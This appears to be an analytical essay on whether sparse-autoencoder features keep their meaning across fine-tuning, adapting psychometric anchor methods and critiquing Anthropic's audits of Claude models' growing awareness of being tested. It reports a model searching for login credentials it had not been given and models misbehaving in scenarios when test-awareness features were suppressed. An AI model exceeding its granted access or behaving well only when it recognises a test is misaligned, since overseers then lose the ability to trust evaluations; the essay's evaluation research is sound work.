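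The company decided in advance to accept a change of up to 5 percentage points relative to the control. On texts with apologies, the difference is 0.8 points. Even if the texts on which the two versions fire overlap as little as possible, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3.0 to 4.6 points, which is within the 5-point margin. This is better evidence of stability than a statistically insignificant difference, which could just mean that the sample was too small. On texts without apologies, the difference is 15 points, with an interval from about 11 to 19, so the feature clearly fails the test there.

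How serious this is depends on how common apologies are. If 100 of every 10,000 real messages contain one, then at the same rates the feature would correctly flag 90 messages and wrongly flag 198 before fine-tuning, and correctly flag 91 and wrongly flag 1,782 after it. Precision would fall from 0.31 to 0.05. A margin of 5 points would allow almost 500 extra false alarms per 10,000 messages, so it might suit a rough survey but not an alarm system.

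### A changed feature, or a model about to apologise?

The easiest explanation to check is that all the feature's scores have shifted upwards. The company can raise the threshold until the feature fires on only 10 of the texts without apologies. If the scores have merely shifted, it will still fire on about 450 of the apologies, and the company can keep the feature with the new threshold. If it now fires on only 300, a shift alone doesn't explain the change.

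Suppose that a new threshold doesn't help and that the apology direction has hardly moved, with a cosine similarity to the original of 0.96 after the real fine-tune and 0.97 after the control. The company then reads the 80 texts and finds that nearly all are requests that its rules forbid the assistant to fulfil. None contains an apology, but the feature fires near the end of each.

The feature's content may have changed, so that it now responds to forbidden requests. Or the feature may still represent apologies, but the model now represents one it is about to write, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't do that", as well as those it reads. Psychologists would call the second case a true difference between the groups rather than a faulty item. Counts of when the feature fires can't separate the two explanations, because forbidden requests and apologetic refusals occur together.

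A test of effect can. The company has the fine-tuned model answer the 80 requests, then answer them again with the feature's contribution removed. As a control, it also removes random features of the same strength. The results might look like this:

| | Answers that refuse | Answers that apologise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 70 | 60 |
| Random features removed | 70 | 59 |
| Feature removed, if it represents a coming apology | 69 | 15 |
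| Feature removed, if it represents a forbidden request | 20 | 17 |

Apologies become rare in the last two rows, so counting only apologies would be misleading. If the feature represents a coming apology, the model still refuses but stops saying sorry. If it represents a forbidden request, the model stops refusing, so it has no reason to apologise.

If removing the feature changes nothing, the test is inconclusive, because other features may carry the same information or the later layers may no longer respond to this one. To check whether the later layers still respond, the company can add the feature's vector to both versions' activations on neutral texts and see whether each version starts to apologise.

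Researchers should also test the feature at several strengths and read the model's answers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a transcript in which the model searched for login credentials it hadn't been given. Moderately strengthening an "unsafe and risky code" feature made the model search less often, because it stopped and refused. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, but in that case the model continued the task by ordinary means. A researcher who measured only how often the model searched for credentials would have seen the same effect in both directions.

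If the feature now represents apologies the assistant is about to write, the company can still use it to predict the assistant's output, but needs a narrower rule for counting customers' apologies, such as ignoring the last tokens before an answer. If the feature now also represents forbidden requests, the company should relabel it and test the new label on new texts. Retraining the dictionary makes sense if the model still separates apologies from other texts, but along a different direction. If no label predicts when the feature fires, the company should drop it.

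Educational testing uses a similar process, in which experts review the items that a statistical test has flagged, then revise or remove them (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021, *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*). A flag on a feature should likewise be treated as a reason to examine it.

### Comparing strengths without choosing anchors

Comparing when the feature fired required no anchor features, because people had labelled which texts contained an apology in both versions. Showing that the feature has become *stronger* on apologies does require anchors or a substitute, because fine-tuning may have changed all strengths by a common factor. According to Chen and colleagues, badly chosen anchors cause more false alarms and make real changes harder to detect.

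Their alternative needs no anchors. Like the median rule described earlier, it looks for the common scale on which the items have shifted least, but it also allows for unequal loadings. If γ_j is how far item j has shifted in the second group and a_j is the item's loading, they choose the c that gives the smallest total:

h(c) = Σ |γ_j − a_j c|

With equal loadings, the method works whenever more than half of the items are unchanged. With unequal loadings, it works whenever the unchanged items have more than half of the total loading, but a majority of items may not be enough. Suppose three unchanged items have loadings of 0.5, and two items with loadings of 2 have each shifted by 1. At c = 0 the total is 2, but at c = 0.5 it is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The method would then flag the three unchanged items as shifted and treat the two shifted items as unchanged.

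Other methods also avoid choosing anchors in advance. Item purification starts with a provisional set of anchors and revises it step by step. Lasso methods add a penalty that sets small shifts to exactly zero, and the items with zero shift become the anchors. Chen and colleagues object that neither method gives valid p-values for individual items. *Statistical inference for the penalized EM algorithm to test differential item functioning* (2023) likewise attributes the lasso's problem to the way the penalty shrinks the estimates. Chen and colleagues' method gives valid p-values and confidence intervals, so a researcher can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items.

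For a feature dictionary, a researcher could run a rough equivalent by taking a few hundred features with labelled texts and measuring how much each one's strength changes on its own concept. Taking logarithms turns a common factor into a common shift, and if each feature counts equally, the best c is the median change. Suppose four features grow stronger by 20%, 25%, 25% and 60%, and the apology feature by 25%. The median is 25%, so the apology feature hasn't changed relative to the others. Chen and colleagues' p-values don't automatically apply to this version, so the researcher would need to estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole documents, as Suvorikova and colleagues did.

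The assumption that most items are unchanged becomes more demanding when loadings can change too. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance*, show that the unchanged items must then fix both the zero point and the size of the unit. They warn that if most items have changed, the method may still flag only a few, and that researchers should treat such a result with caution. This is a concern when a base model is turned into a chat model, which could affect most features. The method is safer for a short round of further training.

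### A published audit: did Claude become more aware of tests?

Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a good case to try the procedure on. Features such as "fake or suspicious content" were more active in the final model than in an early snapshot, so Anthropic concluded that the model's internal recognition of tests had grown stronger. If so, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence that the model will behave well elsewhere.

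The conclusion compares average levels, so it requires scalar invariance for these features, meaning the same direction and the same zero point in both snapshots. The labels must also fit both snapshots. Anthropic checked that reconstruction error and sparsity had stayed stable, but this supports only configural invariance, meaning that the same list of features describes both snapshots acceptably.

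The control texts make it unlikely that a general shift in zero point or scale caused the increase in feature activations on the misbehaviour tests. Such a shift should also have appeared on documents like those used in pretraining, but activations hardly changed there. They changed a lot on random chat questions, but mostly for features that respond to the format of a conversation, such as the colon after "Human". The controls can't exclude a change that affects only certain kinds of text.

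One can compare a feature in both snapshots on the same texts. Anthropic did this on one set of invented scenarios by measuring the features only while the model read the prompt. The "fake or suspicious content" feature increased most there. On the other misbehaviour tests, Anthropic also included the model's answers, and it acknowledges that part of the increase could come from the model's own remarks about being tested.

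The prompt-only result has a different weakness. The scenarios closely resembled ones used in training, so fine-tuning might have taught the model to produce the "fake" vector in response to their format, without making it any more likely to treat a new, realistic test as fake.

On a set of tests about financial crime, the feature that increased most was labeled "Sexual/NSFW roleplay". It presumably responds to roleplay more generally, but the published results don't show whether it was already that broad in the early snapshot or broadened during training. The same question applies to the feature labeled "fake or suspicious content".

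Anthropic picked four features of interest from those that had increased most in a dictionary of more than a million. Some features will always top such a list, whether or not the increase is meaningful. The "fake or suspicious content" feature was in the top ten on all four sets of misbehaviour tests, which is reassuring, though the sets have a lot in common.

Anthropic also tested whether the features affect the model's behaviour, using random features as a control. On 100 of the invented scenarios, the final model said more than 80% of the time that it was being tested, and it never misbehaved. Suppressing any one of the features related to tests or fiction made it say this less often, and suppressing some of them also made it misbehave in up to 8% or 9% of cases. Suppressing ten random features had less effect on what it said about tests and caused no misbehaviour. This is good evidence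 that the test and fiction features affect the final model's behaviour.

With almost any of the vectors suppressed, the early snapshot stopped mentioning tests entirely, and its misbehaviour increased more than the final model's. Anthropic infers that the final model had also improved in ways unrelated to recognising tests. Alternatively, the features may have had less effect after further training. The early snapshot mentioned tests less often to begin with, so its drop to zero doesn't prove that the features' effect weakened.

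A further experiment measured something close to a questionnaire item's loading. Using 1,000 answers from the early snapshot, Anthropic checked whether the features were stronger when the model said it was being tested. They were, but the relationship was modest, and it was weaker when measured on the prompts alone. A test of invariance would repeat this on the final model and compare the two relationships. Anthropic used only the early snapshot because the final one produced too few answers that didn't mention a test.

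The audit therefore gives good evidence that these features influence the final model, but weaker evidence that their increase measures an increase in awareness. It doesn't compare how strongly the features fire in the two snapshots when the concept is present. To do this, researchers could collect real and invented work transcripts, have people rate how artificial each looks, and run them all through both snapshots. If the "fake or suspicious content" feature increased on the artificial transcripts but not on the real ones, Anthropic's interpretation would be much stronger. An increase on both would suggest a broader feature or a model that had become more suspicious in general, and researchers would have to test the feature's effects to tell these apart.

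### Newer audits

To monitor Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic first listed the concepts it wanted to detect, such as deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded), then used pairs of contrasting texts to find matching features. It also discarded cases where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. This is close to the first step of the procedure. Anthropic found that features' effects often changed during post-training, but it found no clear correlation between a feature's effect and how much its activation had shifted. A large increase in activation is therefore a poor guide to which features explain a change in behaviour.

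Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 makes the same kind of claim as the Sonnet one, under the heading "Grader awareness increases during training". To the extent that this claim relies on internal readings, it also requires scalar invariance, because the readings have to mean the same thing early and late in training.

Feature dictionaries are no longer the only tool for such audits. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which turns the activation at a token into a written description. All the activations in that analysis came from one early snapshot, so there was no need to compare versions. But applying the findings to the released model assumes that they still hold after the rest of training.

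Comparing different models is harder still. Anthropic's white-box audits score each transcript from 1 to 10 for whether the model internally treats the situation as a test and acts on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share of transcripts scoring at least 6 was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.2 may well be more aware of tests, but the percentage would also rise if the interpretability tools had become better at putting such states into words, or if the judge had begun giving higher scores for the same evidence. Running the same judge on transcripts with a known answer for each model would help distinguish these explanations.

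The post's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. This is a request for the test of effect, which is needed because a model can recognise every evaluation and still behave the same way in all of them.

### Cost, circular anchors and wrong labels

This procedure is meant for the few features on which a decision depends, since it would be impractical for a whole dictionary. Even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about uninteresting things like syntax, according to researchers writing on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability site. Running 1,000 texts of 200 tokens through three versions of a model takes 600,000 tokens, compared with the 10 million that Paulo and colleagues used to label a dictionary. A screen that takes little compute can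 pick out candidates from the remaining features, as long as the researcher tests them on new texts. Otherwise, features that appeared to change most by chance will be mistaken for ones that really changed.

The control fine-tune is the expensive part of the test. For a large developer, a control as long as the real run could double the cost of training. A shorter control is affordable but will probably underestimate how much harmless change to expect, so a feature that changes only slightly more than that estimate has not clearly failed. The cost is easier to justify because the same control run can be used to test every feature.

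Another objection is that anchors make the argument circular, because a researcher who picks the features that changed least and uses them to show that the others changed has partly assumed the conclusion. Item purification doesn't fully solve this problem. Chen and colleagues note that when several items have changed, they can hide one another's changes and make unchanged items look changed. The best protection is to choose anchors before seeing the comparison, using outside evidence such as labelled texts and reproducibility across seeds, and then to check whether the result holds with a different set of anchors. No choice of anchors would reveal a change that affected every feature in the same way.

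The labels can also be wrong, but random mistakes do limited damage because both versions of the model read the same texts with the same labels. In the invented example, the feature detects 90% of apologies, so if 25 of the 500 texts labelled as having no apology did contain one, it should have fired on about 22 of them before fine-tuning. It fired on only 10. Mistakes of this kind therefore can't account for the 80 new firings, unless the labellers missed the same apologies as the feature did.

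Mistakes that the labeller and the model share are more dangerous. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this problem for Anthropic's audits, where the evaluators come largely from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. If a language model with similar training labelled the company's texts, it might count a forbidden request as apologetic for the same reason that the feature fires on it, and the 80 new firings would look correct. People should therefore label at least a sample of the texts, including many on which the two versions disagree, without knowing which version fired.
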